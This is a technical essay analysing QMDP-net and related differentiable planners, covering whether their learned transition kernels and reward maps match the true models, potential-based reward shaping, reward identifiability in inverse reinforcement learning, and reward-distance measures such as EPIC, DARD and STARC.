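| North | 0.00005 | 0.00015 | 0.00114 |
| Same row | 0.00006 | 0.00003 | 0.00041 |
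| South | 0.00530 | 0.98701 | 0.00585 |

If the grid had the same failure rate as the one used by Karkus and colleagues, the true probabilities were 0.8 for moving south and 0.2 for staying. The learned kernel has the right direction but gives almost no probability to failed moves, so its average move is about 1 cell instead of 0.8. Swapped labels can't explain that difference. It is less clear whether the labels were in the right order, because Collins and Kurniawati don't explain how they identified the "south" kernel. If they recognized it by its contents, its direction was bound to match.

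This kernel has a squared error of 0.075, but squared error doesn't account for where the misplaced probability ends up. A kernel with 0.8 on south and 0.2 on north would have about the same error, 0.08, but a planner using it would calculate its plans with a 20% chance that each move takes the robot backwards.

In open space, a planner can ignore failed moves without choosing any worse. Suppose there is no discounting and value iteration has run long enough for the values to settle. Let s be the robot's cell and sₐ the cell that action a aims at. In the true model:

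Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + 0.8 V(sₐ) + 0.2 V(s)

Subtracting V(s) from both sides gives the amount by which action a falls short of the best action:

Q(s, a) − V(s) = R(s, a) + 0.8 (V(sₐ) − V(s))

Now take a wrong model in which moves never fail and every reward is 1.25 times as large. With the same V, the shortfall is:

1.25 R(s, a) + V(sₐ) − V(s) = 1.25 (Q(s, a) − V(s))

The best action has a shortfall of zero in both models, so the same values V solve both. Every other action falls short by 1.25 times as much in the wrong model, which leaves the order of the actions unchanged. The same holds after the QMDP rule has averaged over any belief. The output layer can even remove the factor of 1.25 by multiplying all the values by 0.8, and the two models then give identical action probabilities. (The averaged V still adds a different constant in each model, but it adds the same amount to every action,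 and a softmax ignores that.)

For example, each step in the true model has a penalty of 0.1 and a move takes 1.25 attempts on average, so the expected penalty for advancing one cell is 0.125. A planner that models each move as always succeeding, with a penalty of 0.125, computes the same total.

A planner would therefore have the same training loss with either model, at least away from walls. With a discount factor slightly below 1, the equivalence is only approximate, but the demonstrations would still do little to push the learned probability of staying toward 0.2. The learned reward images can take any scale, so they can compensate for the error.

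The filter has no rewards that could compensate for such an error. If the robot tries to move ten cells east and gets no useful readings on the way, it advances eight cells on average, but a filter that doesn't model failed moves would place it ten cells away. Later readings might correct the belief, but until then the planner starts from the wrong position.

### Why one copy can be worse than two

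Sharing weights between the two copies of the transition model sometimes gave worse policies, probably because the copies have to meet different demands. Karkus and colleagues give no success rates for the shared version, but they say separate weights let each copy learn its own approximation.

Walls create a similar conflict. The filter's kernel has to cover both open and blocked cells, so the best one may put extra probability on staying. The planner's kernel doesn't need this, because the reward images can penalize any move that would hit a wall. With shared weights, both error signals act on the same 45 numbers, so the result has to be a compromise. Sharing would also put the planner's actions in the filter's fixed order, but that alone should do no harm because the output layer could learn the same order.

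Karkus and colleagues also tested an "Untied QMDP-net", which gives each round of value iteration its own kernels and drops the requirement that the weights in a kernel sum to one. On the 18×18 grid, the planner would then have 54 sets of kernels, none of which need be a probability distribution, so comparing them with the true transition probabilities would mean little. The untied variant did worse than the standard network on the stochastic grid tasks, succeeding on 95.9 per cent against 98.8 per cent, but better in the stochastic maze, with 98.7 per cent against 93.9 per cent.

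When the filter and the planner have separate transition weights, evidence about one set doesn't apply to the other. Zhang and Doshi (2022), in *sIPOMDPLite-Net*, extended the QMDP-net design to a robot that shares its grid with another robot, and also left the two sets separate. They conclude that their network accurately learned the underlying model because its beliefs mostly agreed with the exact ones over a single run of eight steps. The planner's transition weights aren't used to compute those beliefs, so the comparison can't test them. It is also a weak test of the filter's weights, because a robot in this task gets an accurate reading whenever it stands still and listens, and that reading can correct a bad prediction.

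### A transition model trained on observed positions

Shankar, Dwivedy and Guha (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning via Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, built a planner from much the same parts as QMDP-net but trained its transition model separately. Their simulated robot took random actions on a grid and received readings of its position, which could be wrong. A Bayes filter with one learned kernel per action predicted the next belief. The loss was the squared difference between this prediction and a target belief with probability 1 on the cell given by the robot's latest position reading.

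This loss favours the true probabilities. Suppose a move reaches the next cell 80 per cent of the time, the readings are accurate, and the kernel gives that cell a probability q. The target for the cell is 1 in 80 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest, so its average contribution to the loss is 0.8 (1 − q)² + 0.2 q². The minimum is at q = 0.8. A kernel with no failed moves has q = 1 and a higher loss, and the filter has no rewards that could offset it. The kernels can't be swapped between actions either, because the robot's actual action selects the kernel.

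Shankar and colleagues then reversed the learned kernels and used them in value iteration, so a single model served both purposes. They measured the model's squared error with the formula for E above. They also measured replanning accuracy, the share of states in which planning with the learned model gives the same action as planning with the true one. For comparison, they estimated the kernels by counting how often each displacement followed each action. They did this with naive counting, which doesn't use beliefs, and with weighted counting, which spreads each count according to the belief.

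| Method | Position readings | Squared error | Replanning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned filter | Accurate | 0.0210 | 96.9% |
| Either counting method | Accurate | 0.0249 | 96.6% |
| Learned filter | Noisy | 0.1133 | 95.6% |
| Learned filter, with a simpler learning-rate schedule | Noisy | 0.2418 | 93.6% |
| Naive counting | Noisy | 0.1840 | 83.6% |
| Weighted counting | Noisy | 1.0637 | 75.6% |
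| Learned filter, without teacher forcing | Noisy | 3.5614 | 21.1% |

With accurate readings, learning and counting performed almost equally well. Noise raised the learned filter's error more than fivefold, which is understandable because noise made some training targets the wrong cells, but the filter's plans hardly changed. Noise hurt the counting methods much more.

A smaller squared error did not always mean a better plan. Naive counting had a lower error than the learned filter with the simpler schedule (0.1840 against 0.2418), but its plan agreed with the true plan in fewer states, by ten percentage points. Many of the disagreements must also have been between actions of nearly equal value, because when Shankar and colleagues compared the plans' expected rewards, naive counting's was only 0.8 per cent below the original plan's and weighted counting's 0.6 per cent below.

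The filter in the last row trained on its own beliefs, without teacher forcing. Teacher forcing starts each training step from the target belief, here the observed position, instead of the network's previous output. The random initial kernels therefore spread the belief out further at every step, and the network had to learn about motion from beliefs that its own errors had already blurred. The squared error of 3.56 is larger than the 2.56 from swapping two perfect kernels, and relabelling could not explain it because the labels in this filter are fixed.

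QMDP-net also trains on its own beliefs, because it has no observed positions to use instead. Starting with short trajectories limited this problem and may be why the network learned a usable filter, but it did nothing to make the planner's kernels match the true ones.

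## Does the learned reward function match the task's reward?

The planner's reward maps can offset errors in its transition kernels, so a learned reward that differs from the task's is not necessarily a mistake. Karkus and colleagues published the maps for the network trained on the stochastic 18×18 grid, one for each of the five internal actions. The maps give obstacles negative rewards and the goal a positive one. Karkus and colleagues call the learned rewards reasonable but say that they do not directly correspond to the task's rewards. They give no numerical comparison.

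They also plotted the value map, V, after the planner's 54 rounds on a test map. As they expected, cells close to the goal have high values.

### Reading a reward map with its kernel

Karkus and colleagues warn that each learned number is the reward after taking an action, so a reader should interpret it together with the planner's transition probabilities for that action. One reason is that the action labels can be swapped. For example, a reward map with low values just west of every obstacle is right for an action that moves the robot east but wrong for one that moves it west, and a reader needs the planner kernel to tell which action the map belongs to.

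The kernel also affects how large the rewards in the map should be. The planner adds R(s, a) in the cell where the robot acts, so R(s, a) has to be an average over the possible outcomes. From the cell just west of the goal, a move east succeeds with probability 0.8, so the true expected reward is 0.8 × 20 − 0.1 = 15.9, and even a perfect reward map would not contain the task's +20. With a kernel that has no failed moves, the equivalent reward is 1.25 times as large, or about 19.9.

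The negative rewards on obstacles are ambiguous too, because they may combine the task's penalty for bumps with a correction for kernels that ignore walls. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods that infer people's preferences from their travel choices, warns that a learned reward can include the effects of constraints that the model leaves out. Walls are such a constraint. The published maps don't show how much of an obstacle's negative reward comes from the −10 penalty and how much compensates for the missing wall.

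### Changes to the reward that leave the plan unchanged

The learned reward values can't be compared directly with the true ones, even when the kernel is correct, because many reward functions produce the same plan.

Multiplying every reward by a positive number λ multiplies every Q value by λ and leaves the best action the same. QMDP-net's output layer can divide the Q values by λ, so the training loss does not determine the scale of the learned rewards.

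Adding a constant c to every reward adds c(1 + γ + … + γᴷ⁻¹) to every Q value after K rounds. Away from the edges of the map, this is harmless in QMDP-net's planner, which always runs K rounds and has no terminal state. The task itself ends at the goal, so the same change could affect the best behavior there. Adding 0.2 to every reward would turn the penalty of 0.1 per step into a positive reward of 0.1, and a robot could then collect more reward by delaying its arrival. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* treats constant shifts as harmless only when something controls the length of the episode.

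The largest family of changes is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It assigns any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and adds the discounted difference in potential to the reward for each transition:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, use an earlier experiment to illustrate why the added reward should be a difference in potential between states. Researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. With a potential and no discounting, the differences around any closed loop sum to zero, so circling earns no extra reward. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the decision problem,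 any other change to the reward except positive scaling may make a worse policy look best.

The proof that shaping is safe takes a few lines. Once value iteration has settled, the Q values satisfy:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract the average of γΦ(s′) on the right:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) maxₐ′ [Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)]

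The first bracket is the shaped reward, averaged over the next state. The whole line is therefore the same equation as before, with the shaped reward in place of R and Q − Φ in place of Q. So the Q values for the shaped reward are:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The QMDP rule averages these over the belief:

q′(a) = Σₛ b(s) [Q(s, a) − Φ(s)] = q(a) − Σₛ b(s) Φ(s)

The last sum does not depend on the action. All five action values move by the same amount, and QMDP makes the same choice at every belief. (The output layer's probabilities also stay the same if every row of its weight table has the same sum, as in any reordering of the actions.)

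### The same choice from different numbers

Three cells are in a row, with the goal in cell 3. Moves never fail, entering the goal earns 10 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. With the potential Φ = (0, 5, 0), the reward for moving right from cell 1 changes from 0 to 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. The reward for moving right from cell 2 changes from 10 to 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = 5.

| Cell and action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original Q | Shaped Q |
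|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, right | 0 | 4.5 | 9 | 9 |
| 1, stay | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 2, right | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 2, stay | 0 | −0.5 | 9 | 4 |

A robot with belief (0.5, 0.5, 0) values "right" at 9.5 and "stay" at 8.55 under the original reward, and at 7 and 6.05 under the shaped reward. "Right" is worth 0.95 more than "stay" under both rewards, although comparing the rewards cell by cell would show large errors.

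Shaping also changes the value map. The original values are 9 in cell 1 and 10 in cell 2, so they rise towards the goal. After shaping they are 9 and 5, so they fall towards it. Klassen notes an extreme case, in which the potential equals the original value function. Here Φ would be (9, 10, 0), and every value would become zero. "Right" would earn 0 in either cell, while "stay" would earn −0.9 in cell 1 and −1 in cell 2. No action would earn a positive reward, but the robot would still prefer "right" by 0.95.

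High values near the goal, like those in QMDP-net's value map, are therefore not necessary for good plans. They also arise from almost any positive reward at the goal, because the reward spreads outwards with discounting. The value map confirms that reward information spreads across the grid, but it is weak evidence that the learned reward is right.

### When the planner stops early

The proof assumed that the values had settled, but QMDP-net starts from zero and stops after K rounds. With the shaped reward, this gives the same result as running K rounds on the original reward from a starting value of Φ, then subtracting Φ. Wiewiora proved a similar result for trial-and-error learning in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. An agent that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial Q values come from the potential.

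The plan still contains a term from the starting value, equal to γᴷ times the average potential of the cell the robot would reach after K moves. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the corresponding term for a single run of limited length and notes that the final state depends on the policy. Shaping can therefore change which policy is best.

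For example, if the potential of cell 2 were raised from 5 to 20, going right from cell 2 would be worth 10 before the subtraction, and waiting there for all K moves would be worth 20 × 0.9ᴷ. The planner would stay in cell 2 for K = 6, when waiting is worth 10.6, but go to the goal for K = 7, when waiting is worth 9.6. With QMDP-net's 54 rounds, γᴷ would be 0.003 for a discount factor of 0.9, but 0.58 for a discount factor of 0.99.

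The usual remedy is to make the potential zero at the end. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a time-dependent potential that vanishes at the last step. A learned potential will not necessarily meet this condition, so according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) the designer has to impose it. QMDP-net adds the same reward images in every round, so it cannot switch a potential off for the last move. Its freedom to learn shaped rewards is therefore only approximate and depends on γ and K.

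### What the expert's actions reveal about the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Much of the theory assumes an expert who chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value. Such an expert reveals more about the reward than one who always takes the best action, because the probabilities show how much better one action is than another.

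Even so, the potential remains unknown. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the result: if the transition model and discount factor are known, the expert's behaviour determines the reward up to a potential and no further. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward that fits a given policy π over a limited number of steps:

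rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a|s) + νₜ(s) − γ E[νₜ₊₁(s′)]

Here ν is any function of state and time that is zero at the end. Each choice of ν gives a different reward, whose value function is ν. To choose among these rewards, the paper assumes that the true reward is simple in some way, such as being zero in most places. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) instead uses a normalization that selects one reward from each family. This makes the answer unique, but that reward may not be the true one.

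The expert's behaviour also gives no information about rewards in places the expert never goes. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with the dynamics and starting distribution fixed, any reward that fits the behaviour can differ from the true one by shaping and by arbitrary changes at state-action pairs that have zero probability under the expert. QMDP-net applies one reward network to 10,000 maps, so an unvisited cell on one map can resemble a visited cell on another. This reduces the ambiguity at unvisited state-action pairs, but not the ambiguity from shaping.

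Methods that require only that the expert's actions be optimal face a worse problem, because every action is optimal under a constant reward, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) points out. QMDP-net's loss excludes a constant reward, because the planner would then assign equal probability to all five actions, giving a loss of ln 5, or about 1.6, per step.

These results assume the planner is known. If the planner is unknown as well, any reward can explain any behaviour, as *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) discusses. For example, an expert who maximizes a reward behaves exactly like one who minimizes its negative. QMDP-net rules out this reversal by taking a maximum in every round, but its kernels can still adapt to the reward. Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network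 to learn how a demonstrator plans. Learning the planner sometimes gave more accurate rewards than assuming the wrong one, but replacing an exact planner with a differentiable one reduced accuracy by more than this improvement.

### Judging a reward by its plans

Shankar and colleagues trained a planner to learn a reward from an expert's actions, using the same cross-entropy loss as QMDP-net. Because this problem has no unique solution, they concluded that "quantifying the accuracy of the reward estimate is meaningless". They instead measured replanning accuracy and how much expected reward the resulting plan would gain or lose under the original reward.

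| Reward | Transition model | Replanning accuracy | Change in expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | 65.1% | −10.7% |
| Learned | True | 63.5% | −11.4% |
| True | Learned | 95.6% | +0.7% |

The learned reward function was clearly weaker than the learned transition model. With the learned reward, the plan differed from the original in about a third of all states, and correcting the transition model did not help. Expected reward fell by only about 11 per cent, so many of the changed actions must again have been nearly as good as the original ones.

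Replanning accuracy avoids the ambiguity in the reward, but it can miss errors that matter under uncertainty. Suppose "right" is better than "left" by 3 in one cell, and "left" is better by 1 in another. A robot that considers the two cells equally likely should go right. If a learned reward changes these margins to 1 and 3, the best action in each cell stays the same, so replanning accuracy is 100 per cent, but QMDP now chooses left.

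A good plan also tests only part of the learned reward function. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent correctly goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

Outside simulation, researchers can often judge only the whole system. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, had a robot learn a dynamics model from its own attempts and a reward by contrasting those attempts with demonstrations that contained no actions. They report 82 per cent success at picking up and placing an object, which depends on the reward, the dynamics model and the planner together.

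### Distances that ignore harmless differences

The lack of a unique solution makes a raw error score meaningless, but we can still compare rewards after removing the differences that don't affect plans. Gleave and colleagues proposed the first such distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward function to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

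S and S′ are states drawn at random and independently, and A is a random action. Raising the potential of s lowers the first term and raises −E[R(s, A, S′)] by the same amount, so the changes cancel. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way, and the last term removes any constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a chosen set of transitions, which does not depend on their scale. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.71 for unrelated ones.

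With the three cells equally likely, the standard form assigns −2.33 to the step from cell 1 to cell 2 and 4.67 to the step from cell 2 to the goal, under both the original and the shaped reward. But this calculation uses the reward for jumping directly from cell 1 to cell 3, which no action can do. A learned reward may have arbitrary values for such impossible moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room, for which no training data exist. The paper's alternative, DARD, draws the next states from a transition model, so it mostly evaluates possible moves. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, DARD predicted the performance of policies trained on the learned rewards better than EPIC did.

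QMDP-net's reward images also cause a problem for EPIC because they have one number per cell and action, and do not depend on the next cell. Shaping such an image adds a potential averaged over next states, which EPIC does not cancel out as it would ordinary shaping. The EPIC distance between the two reward columns in the three-cell table is 0.17 instead of 0 when "right" and "stay" are equally likely.

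STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), solves this by also treating two rewards as equivalent if they have the same average over next states. One of its standard forms is:

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′)] − V^π(s)

V^π(s) is the value of following a fixed policy π from state s, and S′ is drawn from the transition model. The standardized reward is how much better action a is than π's usual behaviour in s. If π chooses at random between "right" and "stay", then "right" gets 0.74 in cell 1 and 0.91 in cell 2, and "stay" gets −0.74 and −0.91. The original and shaped rewards both give exactly these values. STARC then divides each standardized reward by its overall size to remove scale, and measures the distance between the two.

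The guarantees also differ. Gleave and colleagues proved that regret, the reward lost by optimizing the wrong function, is at most a multiple of the EPIC distance. For an 18×18 grid with five actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and uniform coverage of all 524,880 conceivable transitions, that multiple can reach about 840 million times the size of the reward. Skalse and colleagues object that this bound can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same, and that EPIC can assign a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies identically. They raise similar objections to DARD, for which nobody had proved a regret bound.

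The STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, relative to the difference in return between the best and worst policies. It is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Then the Q values differ only by a scale factor and a potential, so QMDP chooses the same action at every belief, which 100 per cent replanning accuracy does not guarantee.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random decision problems with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. But estimating STARC from samples can be unreliable. In a continuous robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself was about 0.9, although the true distance was 0. The estimates still ranked four altered rewards in the expected order.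 Sampling isn't needed on an 18×18 grid, where a computer can calculate the distance exactly.

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, compare rewards that are known for only some transitions. They point out that a 10×10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, while a robot that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400. Their distance, SRRD, adds further averages to EPIC's standard form so that missing transitions distort it less. They also object that STARC needs a value function, which takes a lot of computation in large problems. Neither concern is serious for QMDP-net on this grid, because its reward network outputs a number for every cell and action, and the grid is small.

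### The learned or the true transition model

DARD and STARC both need a transition model. Someone inspecting QMDP-net can use either the true model or the planner's learned kernels. Wulfe and colleagues allow for a learned model, while Skalse and colleagues recommend using the dynamics of the environment in which the reward will be used.

The distance between the learned and true rewards can depend on the transition model used to compute it. Suppose moves never fail in the planner's kernels, and its learned reward equals the true reward plus shaping by Φ = (0, 5, 0), computed with those kernels. The shaping adds 4.5 to the reward for "right" in cell 1 and subtracts 5 in cell 2. The distance computed with the planner's kernels is zero. But if real moves fail 20 per cent of the time, the same potential should add 3.6 and subtract 4.1, so the distance computed with the true model is positive.

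Walls make the difference larger. In the true model the robot can never be inside an obstacle, and Skalse and colleagues remove unreachable states before they compare rewards. Doing so here would discard the learned values on about a quarter of the cells, including the negative values on obstacles. But QMDP-net's planner depends on those values, because its kernels allow the robot to move into walls.

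An experimenter should therefore standardize both rewards with the planner's kernels to test whether the learned reward works inside the network, in line with the advice to read each reward map beside its kernel. To test whether the learned reward would work in a planner with correct dynamics, the experimenter should use the true model instead. Neither calculation compares the network's whole planning problem with the true one, because each applies a single transition model to both rewards. To compare the whole problems, one could standardize the learned reward with the learned kernels and the true reward with the true dynamics, then compare the results in the cells that the robot can reach. STARC's regret guarantees would not cover this comparison.

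A positive distance would not by itself be a fault in the network. Karkus and colleagues suggest that the learned reward can help QMDP act better than the true reward would with the same kernels. If it does, the distance must be positive, because a distance of zero would mean that QMDP makes the same choices with either reward.

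## Why can a network with a wrong model act better than a planner with the right one?

Karkus and colleagues compared QMDP-net with the QMDP algorithm using the true model, in environments not used to train the network. On some tasks QMDP-net did far better, even though it runs the same algorithm on a learned model.

| Task | Success rate, QMDP with the true model | Success rate, QMDP-net |
|---|---|---|
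| 18×18 grid, deterministic | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 18×18 grid, stochastic | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| Object grasping | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| 29×29 maze, deterministic | 63.2% | 98.0% |
| 19×19 maze, stochastic | 63.1% | 93.9% |
| Hallway2 | 37.3% | 82.9% |

In the mazes, the robot must track its heading as well as its position. It can drive forward, turn left, turn right or stay, and it senses walls relative to its heading, so many places look alike. In Hallway2, the robot starts with no information about where it is. Karkus and colleagues note that Hallway2 was designed to expose QMDP's short-sightedness.

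The network has a large lead over QMDP on tasks where QMDP does badly, and almost none where it does well. The published pictures of learned kernels and rewards come from the stochastic 18×18 grid, where the lead is only 0.7 percentage points. A difference that small could easily arise by chance over 500 test maps. So the errors in that network's model can't have given it much advantage over QMDP, which had little room for improvement on that task.

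### How QMDP gets stuck

Suppose a robot in a maze is at a junction with corridors to its left, to its right and straight ahead. Three junctions in the maze look like this, and the robot believes it is at the first with probability 0.4, the second with probability 0.3 and the third with probability 0.3. The goal is to the left at the first junction, to the right at the second and straight ahead at the third. Each action takes one step, and we can ignore discounting.

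If the robot turns left when the goal is to the right, it needs two more turns to face the goal instead of one turn in total, so it wastes two steps. It also wastes two steps if the goal is straight ahead, because it has to turn back. On average, turning left wastes 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.2 steps, and turning right wastes 1.4. Driving forward into the wrong corridor wastes four steps, because the robot has to turn round and come back, so the average for driving forward is 2.8. Staying wastes one step wherever the robot is, so QMDP chooses to stay. (With only the first two places, equally likely, turning and staying would tie.)

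Staying in place appears to lose little reward because QMDP assumes that the robot will know its position one step later. In the deterministic maze, the sensors make no errors, so a robot that stays gets the same reading again and its belief does not change. QMDP then keeps choosing to stay until the trial runs out of time. Karkus and colleagues describe this deadlock in the 29×29 maze, where the best action is a left turn in some of the possible states and a right turn in others.

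### Wrong rewards that improve the policy

Karkus and colleagues tested whether a wrong model could prevent the deadlock. They altered the rewards of the 29×29 maze by hand, ran ordinary QMDP (with no neural network) on the altered problem, and scored its behaviour with the original rewards.

| Rewards given to QMDP | Success rate | Average steps when successful | Average original reward |
|---|---|---|---|
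| Original | 63.2% | 54.1 | 1.09 |
| Staying costs 20 times as much | 65.0% | 58.1 | 1.71 |
| Staying costs 50 times as much, turning right 10 times | 93.0% | 71.4 | 4.96 |

The second change closed most of the gap between QMDP and QMDP-net. It also improved behaviour on the original task, more than quadrupling the reward earned under the task's original reward function. Potential-based shaping could not have done this, because it does not change which action QMDP chooses at any belief.

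The junction may explain why penalizing staying helped so little until right turns were penalized too. This table shows how much each action wastes there on average, in units of one ordinary step.

| Rewards | Robot's heading | Turn left | Turn right | Forward | Stay | QMDP's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1 | Stay |
| Stay × 20 | Original | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 20 | Turn left |
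| Stay × 20 | After a left turn | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 20 | Turn right |
| Stay × 50, right × 10 | Original | 1.2 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 50 | Turn left |
| Stay × 50, right × 10 | After a left turn | 1.6 | 9.8 | 1.2 | 50 | Forward |

When only staying is heavily penalized, the robot turns left and then right. It is back where it began with the same belief, so it repeats the two turns forever. When right turns are heavily penalized too, the robot has no low-penalty way to undo its left turn, so it drives into the left-hand corridor. That may be the wrong corridor, but the robot gets new readings there, which it can use to work out where it is.

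Left turns are no better than right turns in the real task. A robot that knew its position would do worse with the altered rewards, because it would make three left turns to avoid one right turn. The penalty on right turns helps only because it breaks the symmetry between left and right turns, which QMDP would otherwise alternate.

Altered rewards can't solve every problem of this kind. Suppose a robot should drive forward if it knows which of two places it is in, but the correct turn after that depends on the place. If it is unsure, it should first stop and read a sign. QMDP's action values are weighted averages over the belief, so if it prefers driving forward in both places, it also does so at every mixture of the two. As long as the filter supplies the right belief, no choice of rewards or transitions can make QMDP read the sign only when it is unsure.

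A fully informed robot would never need to read the sign. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) reports that planners built on fully observed solutions fail to take actions of this kind. QMDP may still choose one as a compromise, as it does when it stays at the junction. In the Light Dark benchmark, a robot on a line has to find its position from readings that are more accurate in some places than in others, and it must give up some reward to make a detour for information. According to *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (2022), QMDP instead steers straight for the goal, then rarely takes the final action because the robot's position is still too uncertain.

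### Two puddles

Karkus, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Algorithm Networks for Composable Robot Learning*, studied how learned models adapt to weak planners. A differentiable algorithm network, or DAN, combines several modules, such as a filter and a planner, and trains them together. The paper contrasts two aims for training a model M with adjustable numbers θ:

- for accuracy, choose θ to maximize ℓ(M(θ))
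- for behaviour, choose θ to maximize J(A(M(θ)))

Here ℓ is the likelihood that the model assigns to the observed data, A is the planning algorithm, and J measures how well the resulting policy performs. Only the second aim depends on the planner. We can call a learned model a compensating model when its errors offset a weakness in the planner or another part of the network.

The idea is older than these networks. The survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) describes the "optimal reward problem", which Sorg and colleagues posed in 2010. The problem is to find the reward function that makes an agent with limited reasoning do best on the real task.

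Karkus, Ma and colleagues give two examples small enough to follow by hand. In the first, the robot can see its position on this map:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A (start) | B | C |
| D (puddle) | E (puddle) | F |
| G (apple) | H | I |

The best route to the apple, A, B, C, F, I, H, G, takes six moves. A planner that looks only four moves ahead can't find it, even with a perfect model. After end-to-end training, the model predicted that a move right from A would end in C, two cells away. With moves of this length, the planner can reach the apple in three: right to C, down to I and left to G. The real robot only reaches B on its first move, but it replans from there and still heads in the right direction.

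The model can't lengthen every move this way. A two-cell move down from A would jump over the puddle and land on the apple, so the model has to keep that move short or give it a penalty.

In the second example, the robot can't see its position after the start. It begins in A, directly above a puddle, and has to move right to B before moving down. Each move fails with probability 0.4, leaving the robot in place. A planner that planned with the whole belief would move right several times to be safe. To save computation, the system instead plans as if the robot were certainly in its most likely position.

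After n attempts to move right, the true probability that the robot is still in A is 0.4ⁿ. This is below one half after the first attempt, so the planner acts as if the robot is in B and moves down, despite a 40 per cent chance that it is still above the puddle. End-to-end training raised the model's failure probability above 0.5. If the model's value is 0.6, for instance, it puts the probability of still being in A at 0.6 after one attempt and 0.36 after two. The robot therefore moves right twice before moving down, which cuts the true chance that it is still above the puddle to 16 per cent. Any failure probability between 0.5 and 0.71 leads to two attempts, and one between 0.71 and 0.79 leads to three, so training can change the number of attempts by adjusting this one parameter.

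The belief now wrongly gives A a probability of 0.36 instead of 0.16. Someone who compared it with the exact belief would find a fault in the filter, but the cause is a planner that ignores every position except the most likely one.

### Separate against joint training

Karkus, Ma and colleagues then ran controlled comparisons in simulated 19×19 mazes with furniture. In one version of each system, they trained every model separately on labelled data to make its predictions as accurate as possible. In the other, they trained the models jointly to imitate an expert's actions. They tested each version in 500 new mazes and also examined what the jointly trained models had learned.

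| Limitation of the planner | Success, separate training | Success, joint training | What joint training changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | Not reported |
| Only 25 rounds of value iteration | 59.0% | 97.8% | Actions move the robot farther than they really do |
| The same transition kernel in every cell | 34.2% | 100% | The penalty for collisions is inflated |
| Both of these | 33.2% | 95.0% | A turn and the move after it merge into one action |
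| QMDP, with the position hidden | 63.8% | 99.6% | Staying has a large cost, and transitions break symmetry |

The first row is a control, in which the planner had enough rounds and a transition model that could represent walls. Joint training made almost no difference to the average reward there (12.693 and 12.692). It helped only when the planner had a weakness to offset.

With a shared kernel, the separately trained system had an average reward of −554. A robot that hit a wall on every step of a trial would get a discounted reward of about −909, so the robots that failed must have spent most of their time hitting obstacles. Their kernel was as accurate as a kernel that ignores walls can be. The jointly trained system's kernel also ignored walls, but the system learned larger collision penalties and its robots stopped hitting obstacles.

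The QMDP comparison in the last row is imperfectly matched, in a way that favours separate training. The separately trained system's transition model took account of the map, whereas the jointly trained system used the same kernel everywhere and still did much better. The accurate models did not cause the failures. When Karkus, Ma and colleagues gave similarly accurate models to SARSOP, a near-optimal POMDP planner, it succeeded in every trial, though it sometimes needed more than five minutes to solve a problem.

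The changes that joint training made for QMDP closely resemble those that Karkus and colleagues had made by hand two years earlier, when they raised the penalty for staying and broke the symmetry between left and right. But the 2019 paper describes the learned models only in words, and its experiments did not restore the true values one at a time to find out which changes caused the improvement.

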